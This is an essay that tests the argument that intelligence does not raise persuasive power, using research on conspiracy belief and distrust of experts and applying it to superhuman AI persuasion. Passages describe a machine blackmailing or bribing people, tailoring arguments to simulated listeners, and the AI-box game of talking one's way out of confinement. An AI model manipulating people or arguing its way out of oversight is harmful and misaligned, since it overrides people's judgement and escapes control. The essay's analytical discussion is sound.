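# Does persuasive power grow with intelligence? The evidence from conspiracy belief and distrust of experts

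## The argument from conspiracy belief and distrust of experts

Persuasion is changing other people's beliefs or attitudes by what one says to them. Some teachers, salespeople, preachers and trial lawyers are plainly better at it than others, but it is much less clear whether the better ones owe their success to intelligence. Widespread belief in conspiracy theories and distrust of experts seem to count against the idea. A conspiracy theory is a claim that a powerful group secretly caused an event. Some are verified, such as the Watergate cover-up, but many people believe ones that the evidence does not support. Many people also distrust experts on vaccines or the climate. The experts are presumably more intelligent and surely better informed, yet they have failed to persuade these people, many of whom are intelligent enough to follow their explanations.

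Some people conclude from this that, in general, intelligence does not make people more persuasive, and that an idea spreads because people like it, however good or bad the reasoning behind it is.

1. If persuasive power rose reliably with intelligence, the more intelligent side of a public dispute would win over most people who hear both sides.
2. Experts are the more intelligent side in their disputes with conspiracy theorists.
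3. Many people of average or higher intelligence still side with the conspiracy theorists, or distrust the experts.
4. So persuasive power does not rise reliably with intelligence.
5. What decides whether an idea wins people over is the appeal of the idea.
6. So even a far more intelligent persuader would not be far more persuasive.

Steps (1) to (3) argue from a failed prediction. If intelligence had the supposed effect, the experts would have won, and they have not. Step (5) offers an explanation of the failure. The appeal of an idea is whatever makes people want to attend to it, believe it or repeat it, apart from the evidence for it. A story with a villain has appeal, and so does a theory that makes its believers feel they have seen through a deception. The quality of reasoning is how well the reasons given support the conclusion, which can differ a good deal from how strong they seem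 to the listener. Step (6) applies the lesson to persuaders more intelligent than any so far.

### What counts as persuasion

Bribes and threats can change what people do without changing what they believe. A contributor to *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a thread on LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence), concludes that the most effective method of persuasion is to blackmail or bribe people. On that view, it is "trivial" that machines will one day far surpass humans, since a machine could find out each person's secrets, fears and desires. That may be so, but it uses "persuasion" in a different sense. A man who takes fifty dollars to put a candidate's sign on his lawn may still think the candidate is a fool.

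*Could a superintelligence out-argue a doomer* makes the same distinction in a thought experiment. A superintelligent machine must convince a confident believer in AI catastrophe that catastrophe is unlikely, without bribing him, blackmailing him or physically tampering with his brain. The post argues that if the machine succeeds by rational means, catastrophe probably is unlikely. This inference requires a listener who changes his mind only for good reasons. Extra intelligence would be of little use in convincing such a listener of a falsehood. If the listener also responds to appeal, the persuader has more ways to convince him, and success is weaker evidence that the persuader is right.

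Deserved deference is harder to separate from persuasion. A patient who takes a pill because her doctor has been right for twenty years has changed her mind about the pill, but she did not need to hear an argument for it. A very capable machine might gain influence in this way without being any better at arguing than a good barrister. The distinction also matters for step (3), which groups people who heard the experts' reasons and found them unconvincing with people who will not take an expert's word. Only the first group has resisted an attempt at persuasion in the full sense.

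Flattery, emotional appeals and lies all count as persuasion under this definition, because they work by changing what the listener believes or feels. A theory of persuasion that excluded them would leave out much of what persuaders do.

### Intelligence, expertise and persuasive power

Here, intelligence in people means general cognitive ability as tests measure it. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, quote a broader dictionary definition that includes the ability "to apply knowledge to manipulate one's environment". But other people are part of one's environment, so a gifted persuader would count as intelligent for that reason alone, and the definition would settle whether persuasive power grows with intelligence before any evidence was considered.

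Expertise is knowledge and trained skill in a particular field. It usually takes some intelligence to acquire, but a person can have much more of one than the other. A brilliant poet may know nothing about epidemiology, and a middling student who spends thirty years on mortality tables will know more about them than almost anyone. Social skill, the ability to read people and get on with them, is distinct from both.

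A persuader's effect on listeners is also distinct from the number of listeners. The *persuasive effect* of a message or conversation is the average change in belief or attitude it causes, compared with people whom nobody tried to persuade. *Persuasive power* is a persuader's average persuasive effect on a given audience and issue. *Reach* is the number of people the persuader gets to. Suppose a friend persuades one person in five to give up a false belief but talks to only ten people, so he changes two minds. A video that persuades one viewer in a thousand changes ten thousand minds if ten million people watch it. The video has vastly more influence because of its reach, despite having far less persuasive power. A conspiracy theory with millions of believers may therefore owe very little to the persuasive power of its promoters.

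Measuring persuasion requires a comparison. Suppose an experiment randomly divides a thousand volunteers into two equal groups. People in one group talk for ten minutes with somebody who argues against a conspiracy theory, while those in the other, the control group, talk about gardening. Afterwards, 40 per cent of the control group believe the theory, compared with 30 per cent of those who heard the arguments. The persuasive effect is 10 *percentage points*, which is a 25 per cent reduction relative to the control group. Without a control group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from changes in people's answers that would have happened anyway.

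Researchers often report the link between a trait and an outcome as a *correlation coefficient*, *r*, which runs from −1 to +1. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Suppose the correlation between test scores and persuasive effect were 0.3 across several hundred speakers. Speakers who scored one standard deviation above average on the test (about 15 points on the usual IQ scale) would then average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in persuasive effect, though many high scorers would still be less persuasive than many low scorers.

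The machines in this dispute are mostly *language models*, computer programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "the capital of France is", a language model assigns a high probability to "Paris". It can write an essay or hold a conversation by producing one likely continuation after another. The closest thing it has to intelligence is its capability, meaning how well it does across many different tasks. A small model with better training can be more capable than a larger one.

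### What "rising with intelligence" could mean

People who say that persuasion does or does not "scale" with intelligence can have different curves in mind. The table below shows four, with made-up persuasive effects (in percentage points) for persuaders at four equally spaced levels of intelligence.

| Shape | Effects at the four levels | Does step (4) deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 4, 8, 12, 16 | Yes |
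| Diminishing returns | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | Yes, if "reliably" means "always at least a little" |
| Ceiling | 4, 8, 8, 8 | No |
| Rise, then fall | 4, 8, 6, 3 | No |

In the row for diminishing returns, more intelligence always helps, so step (4), taken strictly, is false. But each extra unit helps less than the one before, so if the best human persuaders are already near the right-hand end of the row, step (6) is still roughly true. Someone could therefore reject step (4) and keep the conclusion. Step (6) could also be wrong even if step (4) holds for every human dispute anyone has observed. This would happen if persuasive power stayed flat across the range of intelligence in which experts and conspiracy theorists differ, then rose again much further up.

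"Reliably" can also refer to how closely individuals follow the curve. A curve may rise on average even when individuals are scattered widely around it, as with the correlation of 0.3 above. Such a rise is compatible with one side losing one dispute, or ten.

So a good deal depends on where humans stand on the curve, and conspiracy belief by itself says little about that.

### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

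The argument comes up mostly in debates over whether a superintelligent machine could talk people into anything. Forum writers use "superintelligence" to mean a system better than humans at more or less everything; *The Three AI Pills* describes AI able to do "approximately all the things better than you". The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among the powers such a machine might develop.

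Persuasion is the item on Bostrom's list that Barak and Edelman find hardest to believe. They write that being far more intelligent than a dog is little help in getting it to give up its bone, and that the same goes for a child who won't hand over a toy. This example supports step (6) without relying on conspiracy theories, since the gap between a human and a dog is far wider than the gap between an expert and a layman, and the human still fails to persuade the dog. They also claim more generally that intelligence has diminishing returns wherever success depends on many people who are hard to predict. Past a certain point such systems are chaotic, and a superior analyst can foresee them no better than someone with a sensible rule of thumb.

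Barak and Edelman also reproduce Swedish army entrance test scores for men in elite occupations. Members of parliament scored about 0.7 of a standard deviation above the average and mayors about 0.6, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They use these figures to argue that long-range leadership does not require the very highest intelligence. Because politicians depend on winning people over, a sceptic could also cite the figures as evidence that persuasion does not require it either. This evidence is weak, since a party list or a safe seat can put a poor persuader into parliament. The politicians also scored well above average, which would be surprising if intelligence were useless to them.

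Other sceptics argue that persuasion may have a low skill ceiling. Nobody can be much better at noughts and crosses than a careful ten-year-old, whereas chess leaves room for enormous differences in strength. These sceptics say that games with clear rules and quick feedback tend to have high ceilings, and that persuasion has neither. A politician who seems to be a genius at it may be the right person at the right moment. Listeners, unlike chess positions, also resist. Some sceptics add that humans have competed to persuade one another for as long as they have had language, so natural selection may already have brought them close to the limit, which it did not do in mathematics.

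Believers in superhuman persuasion have a reply to the dog example. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* argues that he is clearly better than another dog at getting a bone from a dog, because he can distract it or offer it something it wants more. Returns to intelligence may diminish without being negligible. By the definition above, however, neither tactic is persuasion, since the offer is a bribe and distraction doesn't change the dog's beliefs about the bone. In the same discussion, a co-author of the essay says he does not deny that chief executives and presidents can have talent.

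Those who believe that persuasive power grows with intelligence also question whether the best human persuader on record marks the upper limit. Different people fall for different persuaders, some for a preacher and others for a salesman, so a machine that could switch between the manners of the best human persuaders would succeed with more people than any one of them. It could also study each listener beforehand and test arguments on a simulation of that person. Such a machine could be far more persuasive than any human without being irresistible. Sceptics sometimes refute the claim that a machine could be irresistible and think they have also refuted this weaker claim.

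There is also evidence from AI systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, says that experiments are already proving them wrong, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports a study of 18,978 conversations in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. The reply also argues that intelligence has always gone together with power over one's surroundings, and that if the most powerful people are not the cleverest, they hire the cleverest. On this view, intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. But this is a claim about getting things done in general, and someone who accepts it could still doubt that the clever people they hire would be any good at changing minds.

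In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer trevor1 proposed that some combination of 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30 per cent of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could find it. One commenter replied that the most influential short messages ever written are probably close to the limit for a message sent to everyone, because millions of people already compete to write them and a new idea without the right kind of appeal cannot compete. This is the same claim as step (5). But the commenter thought that "the sky's the limit" for messages written to fit one particular person. Another disagreed, arguing that the machine would have limited time to search and an imperfect model of its target, so it might sell him a fifty-dollar product but could never talk him into violence against someone he loves.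 A third asked what "convinces" meant, since ticking a box on a survey straight after reading is a very small change of mind. trevor1 conceded that the point about competition went a long way towards settling the question.

The best-known demonstration offered by those who believe persuasive power grows with intelligence is the "AI-box experiment", in which one person plays a confined machine and tries to persuade another to let it out through conversation alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, reported winning some of these games but did not publish the conversations. A critic in the discussion of trevor1's posts says that his opponents' gullibility would explain his wins just as well.

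### Where the argument is open to attack

Step (1) is about people who *hear both sides*, and few people do. If someone has watched forty videos about a faked moon landing and never read an engineer's reply, their belief doesn't show that the reply is unpersuasive. If most believers are like this, their beliefs reflect how widely each side's arguments spread, and step (3) is little evidence about persuasive power.

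Another problem is that steps (1) and (3) can both be true. According to step (1), the more intelligent side will win over *most* people, while according to step (3), *many* resist. If 70 per cent of an audience sides with the experts and 30 per cent with the conspiracy theorists, both steps hold. A defender of the argument could strengthen step (1) to say that the more intelligent side will win over nearly everyone, but then a believer in the power of intelligence would have less reason to accept it.

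Step (2) conflates intelligence with knowledge. Virologists obviously know more about viruses than their opponents do, but it is a separate claim that they are more intelligent than the most successful promoters of conspiracy theories. Those promoters are the relevant comparison because they compete for an audience every day. An expert who cares about his reputation also has to stay close to the evidence, while his opponent can say whatever appeals most to the audience. If the expert loses, this restriction may have hurt him more than his intelligence helped him.

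Step (5) does not follow from step (4). Even if intelligence does not decide who persuades, something other than appeal might, such as trust in the speaker, what the listener already believed, or what his friends would think of him if he changed his mind. A clever persuader may also be able to create appeal, since a large part of an advertiser's job is finding out what people want to hear and saying it well. If so, step (5) could be true without supporting step (6).

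Step (6) also extrapolates. Experts and conspiracy theorists are all human, and the differences in intelligence between them are small compared with the difference step (6) concerns. Even if persuasive power seems not to change with intelligence over that small range, it may stay flat, rise or fall outside the range that anyone has measured.

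## Who believes conspiracy theories, and what intelligence has to do with it

According to step (3), many people of average or higher intelligence side with the conspiracy theorists. This would be false if hardly anyone believed conspiracy theories, or if nearly all believers had low test scores.

### How many people believe

Some conspiracy theories have a large following. In a survey by Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, 28 per cent of EU citizens thought that governments had made some viruses in laboratories to reduce people's freedom, and 26 per cent thought that someone was hiding a cure for cancer from the public. Another 17 or 18 per cent were unsure about each claim (cited in Pilch, Turska-Kawa and colleagues, 2023, *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*).

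The political scientists Oliver and Wood asked a representative sample of US adults about seven conspiracy theories. About 55 per cent agreed with at least one, according to *Psychometric assessments of Persian translations of three measures of conspiracist beliefs*. That survey is more than ten years old, and the share who agree with "at least one" depends heavily on the length of the list. If 10 per cent of people believe each of seven theories, the share who believe at least one is 10 per cent when the same people believe all seven, but 52 per cent when the beliefs are independent. Real surveys fall in between, because people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others.

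Fewer people endorse the strangest theories. In a 2013 poll that Pilch and colleagues also cite, 4 per cent of Americans, or around ten million adults, agreed that "shape-shifting reptilian people control our world by taking on human form". In *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, the philosopher Levy (2026) thinks most of them don't believe it, because he doubts that so many people could believe such a thing and still hold down a job or find the supermarket.

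The format of the question accounts for some of the excess. At the height of Pizzagate, the claim that senior Democrats were holding children captive under a Washington pizza restaurant, around a third of Americans told pollsters it was "definitely" or "probably" true. "Probably true" is a much weaker answer than "definitely true", and someone who picks it may have just heard of the theory from the pollster and may simply think badly of politicians. Some people also tend to agree with any statement a pollster puts to them.

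Careless answers distort a poll most when the belief is rare. Suppose ten people in a thousand really believe in the reptilians, and 3 per cent of the other 990 tick the wrong box. The poll will then show about 4 per cent believing, and three quarters of the people counted as believers will have misclicked. Believers misclick too, but there are too few of them for their mistakes to cancel out the others.

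Other people give false answers on purpose. Levy describes an experiment by Schaffner and Luks, who showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's first inauguration and at Barack Obama's, and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was obviously bigger, yet a substantial minority of Trump voters picked Trump's. They could see the difference but used the question to show support for their side, which psychologists call *expressive responding*.

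Some survey respondents are also trolling. During the pandemic, 4 per cent of people in a US Centers for Disease Control survey said they had drunk or gargled bleach or another cleaning product to fight COVID-19. When Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with a larger sample, 8 per cent said so. They also added questions to catch jokers and people who weren't reading, such as whether the respondent had ever died of a heart attack. After they removed everyone who failed, twelve people remained who said they had swallowed a cleaning product. Nine had clicked "yes" by accident, two had swallowed the product by accident, and the last claimed to be twenty years old with four children and to weigh 1,900 pounds.

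Levy and his colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six familiar conspiracy theories and one they had made up, in which the Canadian army is breeding giant, super-intelligent raccoons to invade nearby countries. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed 4.08 of the other six on average, compared with 0.50 for people who rejected it. Of those who endorsed the raccoon theory, 56 per cent also agreed both that the coronavirus does not exist and that 5G phone networks spread it.

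Levy takes this as strong evidence of insincerity. The same pattern could come from people who click "probably true" all the way down the page without reading, or from a few very gullible people. Insincere and careless answers both make the survey overcount believers, so figures for the bizarre theories are probably much too high. But such answers are unlikely to fully explain the figures for more ordinary theories. Even if half of the 28 per cent in the Eurobarometer survey were joking or careless, about one European in seven would still believe the virus theory.

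### The correlation with intelligence

Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, pooled 145 samples, some of them unpublished, in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of conspiracy belief and reflective thinking, the habit of stopping to check an answer that springs to mind. In a typical question from the usual test of reflective thinking, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents first, but the answer is five. The correlation between reflective thinking and conspiracy belief was −0.189, and 94 per cent of the individual estimates were negative. When the researchers counted only tests with right answers and only belief in specific theories, the correlation was −0.219.

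People's descriptions of their own thinking predicted belief in specific theories less well, at −0.146. CREST's *Meta-analysis of psychological, cognitive and personality correlates*, a guide from a research centre on security threats, likewise reports that analytical thinking protects against conspiracy belief more clearly when researchers test it than when they ask people how analytical they are, which people sometimes overestimate.

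Reflection overlaps with intelligence, but psychologists disagree about how much the bat-and-ball test measures ability rather than habit. Stasielowicz (2022) included cognitive ability among the twelve traits in a meta-analysis of 686 correlations from 127 samples. People with lower ability were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, but the link was weak and on the edge of statistical significance. *Reasoning ability predicts irrational worldview but not conspiracy belief* reports no link between conspiracy belief and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge. So −0.20, if anything, overstates how strongly intelligence itself is associated with disbelief.

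Weak associations are common in research on conspiracy belief. PsyPost's *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories?* describes a meta-analysis of 158,473 people that covered 52 motives and personality traits and found that nearly all had some association with conspiracy belief. With so many influences, no single one is likely to determine who believes.

The relation may not be a straight line either. Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs*, sorted 430 Swedes, about half of them high-school students, into four groups by strength of belief. The strongest believers and the strongest disbelievers both described themselves as more analytical than the people in between did. The groups did not differ on the reflection test, but the group of strong believers had fewer than forty people, so the researchers could easily have missed a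 difference of the size Yelbuz and colleagues found.

*Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* points out that in nearly all these studies, the researchers asked only about theories that lack evidence. This is a problem because a participant who answers "false" to everything gets a perfect score, even if they would also have answered "false" to Watergate.

Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026), in *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, fixed this by including both verified and unverified conspiracy claims. They asked 663 people from many countries how strongly they believed 16 claims of each kind, on a scale from 0 to 9, and scored how well each person told the two kinds apart. The score is equivalent to the chance that a person believes a randomly chosen verified claim more than a randomly chosen unverified one, with a tie counting as half. Someone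 who believes every claim equally, or believes none, scores 0.5, and someone who always believes the verified claims more scores 1. The average was 0.61, not much better than guessing.

The participants also took a general knowledge quiz, a test of scientific reasoning and a reflection test. In each cell of the table, the first number is the correlation in this sample, and the second is the correlation in a repeat of the study with 343 Americans.

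| Test | Belief in unverified conspiracies | Belief in verified conspiracies | Telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −0.20; −0.26 | 0.06; 0.18 | 0.32; 0.41 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.23; −0.34 | −0.03; 0.06 | 0.29; 0.41 |
| Cognitive reflection | −0.19; −0.29 | 0.01; 0.04 | 0.28; 0.34 |

People who did well on the tests were more doubtful of the unverified claims but not of the verified ones. Ability is associated with telling the two kinds apart, which the older studies measured only in part. In the first of these samples, people who rejected almost everything averaged 71.4 out of 100 on the knowledge quiz, about the same as people who believed almost everything (71.1). Those who could tell verified from unverified claims averaged 77.9. Among the Americans, the blanket sceptics scored higher than the blanket believers on reflection and scientific reasoning, but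 the gap disappeared once Robson and colleagues controlled for the sceptics' slightly better ability to tell the claims apart.

The sixteen-question quiz measures knowledge rather than intelligence. Robson and colleagues also invited people who strongly believed at least one fringe claim and people who rejected all of them, but left out most of those in the middle. This tends to make a correlation larger than it would be in the general public, and it means their samples can't be used to estimate how common conspiracy belief is.

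### What a correlation of −0.20 means

Suppose that intelligence and conspiracy belief both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of −0.20. People with an IQ of about 115, one standard deviation above average, would on average be 0.20 standard deviations below the general average in conspiracy belief. But their beliefs would vary almost as much as the whole population's, with a standard deviation about 0.98 times as large (√(1 − 0.20²)). About 42 per cent of them would therefore have above-average conspiracy belief, compared with 58 per cent of people with an IQ of about 85.

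Someone with above-average belief in conspiracy theories may still not believe much, since the average may be low. But the same arithmetic applies to belief in a specific theory. If 28 per cent of the public think that governments make viruses to reduce people's freedom, about 21 per cent of people with an IQ of 115 should think so, compared with 35 per cent of people with an IQ of 85. The ratio grows as belief gets more extreme. The most conspiracy-minded tenth of the population would include 6.5 per cent of people with an IQ of 115 and about twice that share, 13.5 per cent, of people with an IQ of 85, even though many people would call the underlying correlation negligible.

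Noisy tests may make the relation look weaker than it is. If luck accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in each score, an observed correlation of −0.20 would mean a true one of about −0.29, and the 42 per cent would fall to 38. But a handful of careless respondents can make belief look more closely tied to low ability than it is, because people who click at random will fail the reflection test and also endorse some conspiracy theories.

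Even after these corrections, there are many intelligent believers, because a fifth of the people with an IQ of 115 is a large number. The first half of step (3) is therefore true.

### Why ability protects so little

Ståhl and van Prooijen (2017) proposed in *Epistemic Rationality* that scepticism about unfounded beliefs requires both sufficient cognitive ability and a motive to be rational. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for conspiracy theories in particular is thin. In their first study, analytic thinking was associated with less conspiracy belief only among people who thought it important to base their beliefs on evidence. Their second study did not replicate this result for conspiracy beliefs. Pilch and colleagues mention some further support from an experiment in which intelligence was associated with lower conspiracy belief when the researchers had first prompted participants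 to think about rationality.

There is better evidence that intelligent people are not much fairer to views they dislike. In *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs*, Bensley (2023) describes a study of *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already thinks. Students who smoked rated the health risks of smoking lower than students who didn't. Those with high scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, showed about as much bias as those with low scores.

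Bensley's example is Arthur Conan Doyle, a trained physician and the creator of Sherlock Holmes. Conan Doyle believed he was talking to his dead son through a medium, although his friend Houdini had told him how mediums did their tricks. He also believed that some children had photographed fairies. Yet he could be sceptical when his work called for it, and once reported his doubts about a new theory of tuberculosis while his own wife had the disease.

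People can miss a flaw in an argument when they agree with its conclusion. Levy notes that most people judge this argument valid: all animals need water; dogs need water; therefore dogs are animals. The mistake is obvious if "roses" replaces "dogs". People have the logical skill to catch it in both cases, but have no reason to use it when the conclusion already looks right.

Knowledge may even help someone defend a partisan belief. The University of Michigan's *Why smart people are more likely to believe fake news* reports a survey of white Republicans by Ashley Jardina. Among the more conservative respondents, belief in the "birther" theory, that Barack Obama was not born in the United States, was strongest in those who knew the most about politics. They may have used what they knew to build a better case for the theory. But people who know a lot about politics also follow it closely, so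 they may have heard the theory more often, and from politicians they trusted.

The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues tried to test the first explanation by giving people a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually got the right answer. When the same numbers were about gun control, they got it right mainly when the answer suited their politics. This made them more polarised than everyone else, but later attempts to replicate that extra polarisation have failed. It is therefore safer to say that intelligence does little to reduce partisan reasoning than to say that it makes such reasoning worse.

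### Ignorant, careless about experts, or badly supplied

Lack of knowledge seems to explain only some conspiracy belief. Robson and colleagues' results lend that explanation some support, since people who know more tend to be better at telling good claims from bad. But devoted believers have often read far more about their subject than the people laughing at them. A flat-earther who has been arguing for ten years can talk about eclipses and horizons for an hour. Most people who know that the earth is round have never had to argue for it, so they couldn't answer him.

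Perhaps believers lack a good rule for weighing experts. The passer-by who can't answer the flat-earther is still right to walk away. She reckons that if eclipses refuted the round earth, some astronomer would have noticed by now, and that is a good reason even though it doesn't depend on knowing anything about eclipses. Philosophers call it *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how far to trust a source or one's own reasoning. The flat-earther gives it almost no weight. Some evidence also suggests that believers are worse than equally knowledgeable people at judging which of their own answers are correct. But deferring to experts can also mislead. Someone who dismissed every accusation that respectable institutions denied would be right about the moon landing but wrong about the tobacco companies, and Robson and colleagues' blanket sceptics make this same mistake.

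Levy rejects both explanations. He calls a belief *bad* if the evidence overwhelmingly contradicts it and the believer is in an excellent position to know this, and he argues that most people with bad beliefs are reasoning perfectly well. Hardly anyone can personally check whether the climate is warming or vaccines work. Even a glaciologist takes the atmospheric physics on trust. So everyone has to rely on what others tell them, and it makes sense for them to trust people who seem competent and seem to wish them well. To a Republican voter, a Republican politician seems to meet both conditions. If the politician says that climate science is a fraud, a voter who believes him is reasoning in the same way as a Democrat who believes the scientists, but they trust different people. Levy adds that people who distrust the authorities have often had good reason to.

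Unlike the other two, his view explains why intelligence makes so little difference. A good reasoner who starts from bad sources will reach bad conclusions, and may reach them faster. His view also fits Robson and colleagues' finding that trust in experts correlated at −0.49 with belief in unverified conspiracies, well over twice as strong a link as for general knowledge. But the correlation can't show whether the distrust or the belief came first, since someone who comes to believe that doctors are hiding a cure for cancer will stop trusting doctors.

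Two findings are difficult for Levy to explain. First, when Robson and colleagues analyzed trust, knowledge and the other traits together, knowledge and scientific reasoning still predicted who could tell verified claims from unverified ones. If only whom people trust mattered, these should have added nothing to the prediction. Second, Robson and colleagues cite an experiment by Frenken and others that used conspiracy theories about an invented country. Nobody had grown up trusting or distrusting its politicians, yet less reflective people were still more likely to accept the implausible theories, though not the plausible ones. Levy could reply that people apply their general opinion of governments even to an invented country, but that would not easily explain why reflection mattered only for the implausible theories.

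Levy argues that relying on others is rational only as long as we stay alert to signs that they are unreliable. Someone who follows a broadcaster through five failed predictions of the end of the world has ignored such signs. Nobody has measured how many believers are like this and how many have never seen their sources fail. Levy accepts that researchers do not yet have a decisive way to tell biased reasoning from sound reasoning that starts from different assumptions.

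Conspiracy belief probably depends a good deal on whom people trust, and less on their ability and knowledge. None of the three explanations supports the view that most believers are too unintelligent to follow the experts.

### Are intelligent listeners harder to persuade?

Psychologists were asking this long before anyone surveyed belief in reptilians. In the 1960s William McGuire suggested that persuading someone takes two things. The listener has to take the message in, which he called *reception*, and then has to accept it, which he called *yielding*. The chance of persuading the listener is the first probability multiplied by the second:

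P(persuasion) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

A more intelligent listener understands more of what he hears, but he also finds more wrong with it. To use made-up numbers, a listener of low intelligence might understand a difficult argument 30 per cent of the time and accept it 80 per cent of the times he understands it, so it persuades him 24 per cent of the time. For an average listener the figures might be 60 and 60, which makes 36 per cent, and for a very intelligent one 90 and 20, which makes 18. In this example, the average listener is the easiest to persuade. If the message is a slogan that everyone understands, listeners differ only in how readily they accept it, and the least intelligent listener is the easiest to persuade.

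In a 1992 meta-analysis of experiments, Rhodes and Wood found that less intelligent listeners generally changed their minds more than intelligent ones. This suggests that intelligent listeners' ability to think of objections usually outweighs their better understanding of the message, which would otherwise make them easier to persuade.

On McGuire's account, a listener must both follow an explanation and accept it, and intelligence makes the first easier but the second harder. This weakens the sceptical argument's use of intelligent believers, which assumes that experts should find them easy to win over because they can follow the explanation. Someone clever enough to understand an engineer's report on the collapse of a building is also clever enough to find a sentence in it that looks odd. An expert who fails to convince him may be a very good persuader facing a difficult listener.

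It also explains how intelligence can make people somewhat less likely to accept a conspiracy theory when they first hear it, without affecting whether they keep believing it once they do. If an intelligent person accepts the theory, he can use the same skill at finding objections against everyone who tries to talk him out of it.

### What believers can tell us about persuaders

The spread of conspiracy theories shows that a persuader can't count on listeners to accept what the evidence supports, even when they can understand it. Many will never check a claim that comes from a friend, and some would rather not know whether it is true. Anyone who wants to change their minds has to have their trust or reach them through someone who does.

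This evidence shows much less about how intelligent the successful persuaders are. All the tests described above, including the bat-and-ball question, were given to the audience and not to the people who make the videos and write the books. A theory that appeals slightly more to people with low scores need not come from someone with a low score, because a clever fraud would aim at exactly those people, just as he would aim at the lonely or the recently bereaved.

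Conan Doyle believed in the fairies and wrote a book about them, and his name helped greatly to make the photographs famous. A survey of his readers would have found people who believed something absurd, but researchers could not have used it to judge the intelligence of the man who had convinced them. To find out whether his intelligence made him more persuasive, they would have had to compare him with a less intelligent writer who showed the same photographs to the same readers.

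## How far experts are distrusted, and why

It is broadly true that experts are the more intelligent side (step 2) and that many people of average or higher intelligence distrust them (the second half of step 3). But these claims support the argument less than they seem to, because few people who distrust experts think the experts are stupid.

### How many people distrust scientists

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, asked 71,922 people the same twelve questions about scientists between November 2022 and August 2023. On a scale from 1 (very low trust) to 5 (very high), the average was 3.62, and no country had low trust overall. The survey ran online, and in some countries, including India and Kenya, only in English or French, so it probably overrepresented educated people there.

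Trust in science has fallen since 2020. The health research foundation Wellcome (2026) surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries for its latest Global Monitor. In the 108 countries that also took part in earlier rounds, the share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77 per cent in 2018 to 80 per cent in 2020, then fell to 72 per cent in 2025, according to Eurasia Review's *Trust In Science Falls Fastest Among Those Left Behind* (2026). The share with little or no trust rose from 13 per cent in both earlier rounds to 19 per cent in 2025.

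In October 2025, 77 per cent of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down from 87 per cent in April 2020 (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose confidence dropped 22 points by the end of 2021 and has stayed near that level since. It is now 65 per cent, compared with 90 per cent among Democrats.

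There is less recent evidence about doctors. Wellcome's first Global Monitor, from 2018, found high trust in doctors and nurses worldwide. The nearest American figures are for medical scientists. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 79 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them in October 2025, down from 89 per cent in April 2020 and 84 per cent in 2016. The share with "a great deal" of confidence was 29 per cent, up from 24 per cent in 2016. It had reached 43 per cent in the first weeks of the pandemic, an unusually high starting point for any trend measured from 2020.

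The share of people counted as distrustful also depends on whether a survey offers a middle answer. Pew's question doesn't, and 22 per cent of Americans chose one of its two negative answers. Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026) offered a middle answer, which 19 per cent chose, and only 14 per cent disagreed that they trust science and scientists. The two questions are also worded differently, but some of the people Pew counts as distrustful probably have no firm view.

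These surveys did not test intelligence, so education has to serve as a rough proxy. Cologna and colleagues found almost no link between a university education and trust (a standardised coefficient of 0.035, where 0 means no link), and in most countries no credible link. In the American data, 84 per cent of graduates had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, compared with 73 per cent of everyone else. Among Republicans, the figures were 70 and 63 per cent. So about one American graduate in six, and three Republican graduates in ten, have little confidence in scientists. That is many people, so the second half of step (3) is true. But they are still a minority, and the prediction in step (1) was only that the more intelligent side would win over most people.

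### Trusting scientists and believing what they say

General trust in science is a poor predictor of whether people accept a particular piece of advice. Gale reports in *Trust in science falls as Covid-era confidence fades, finds global survey* that when a doctor or nurse recommends a vaccine, 34 per cent of people want it immediately, 48 per cent prefer to think about it, and 15 per cent don't get vaccines at all. Only 36 per cent of those who want the vaccine immediately have a lot of trust in science, compared with 18 per cent of those who refuse vaccines.

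Trust in an official body can also fall sharply while trust in scientists barely changes. In spring 2025, 77 per cent of Americans trusted the health recommendations of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A year later, after a change in the leadership of the federal health agencies, 50 per cent did, according to SSRS's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year* (2026). Confidence in scientists in general hardly changed between Pew's surveys of October 2024 and October 2025. Partnership to End Addiction (2026) reports a February 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of Americans had confidence in the agencies' career scientists, but only about four in ten had confidence in the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

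Someone who stopped trusting the CDC because of its new leaders would appear to distrust experts, though he might agree with nearly everything its scientists believe. The intelligence of the agency's staff also cannot have changed enough in a year to explain a 27-point fall in trust.

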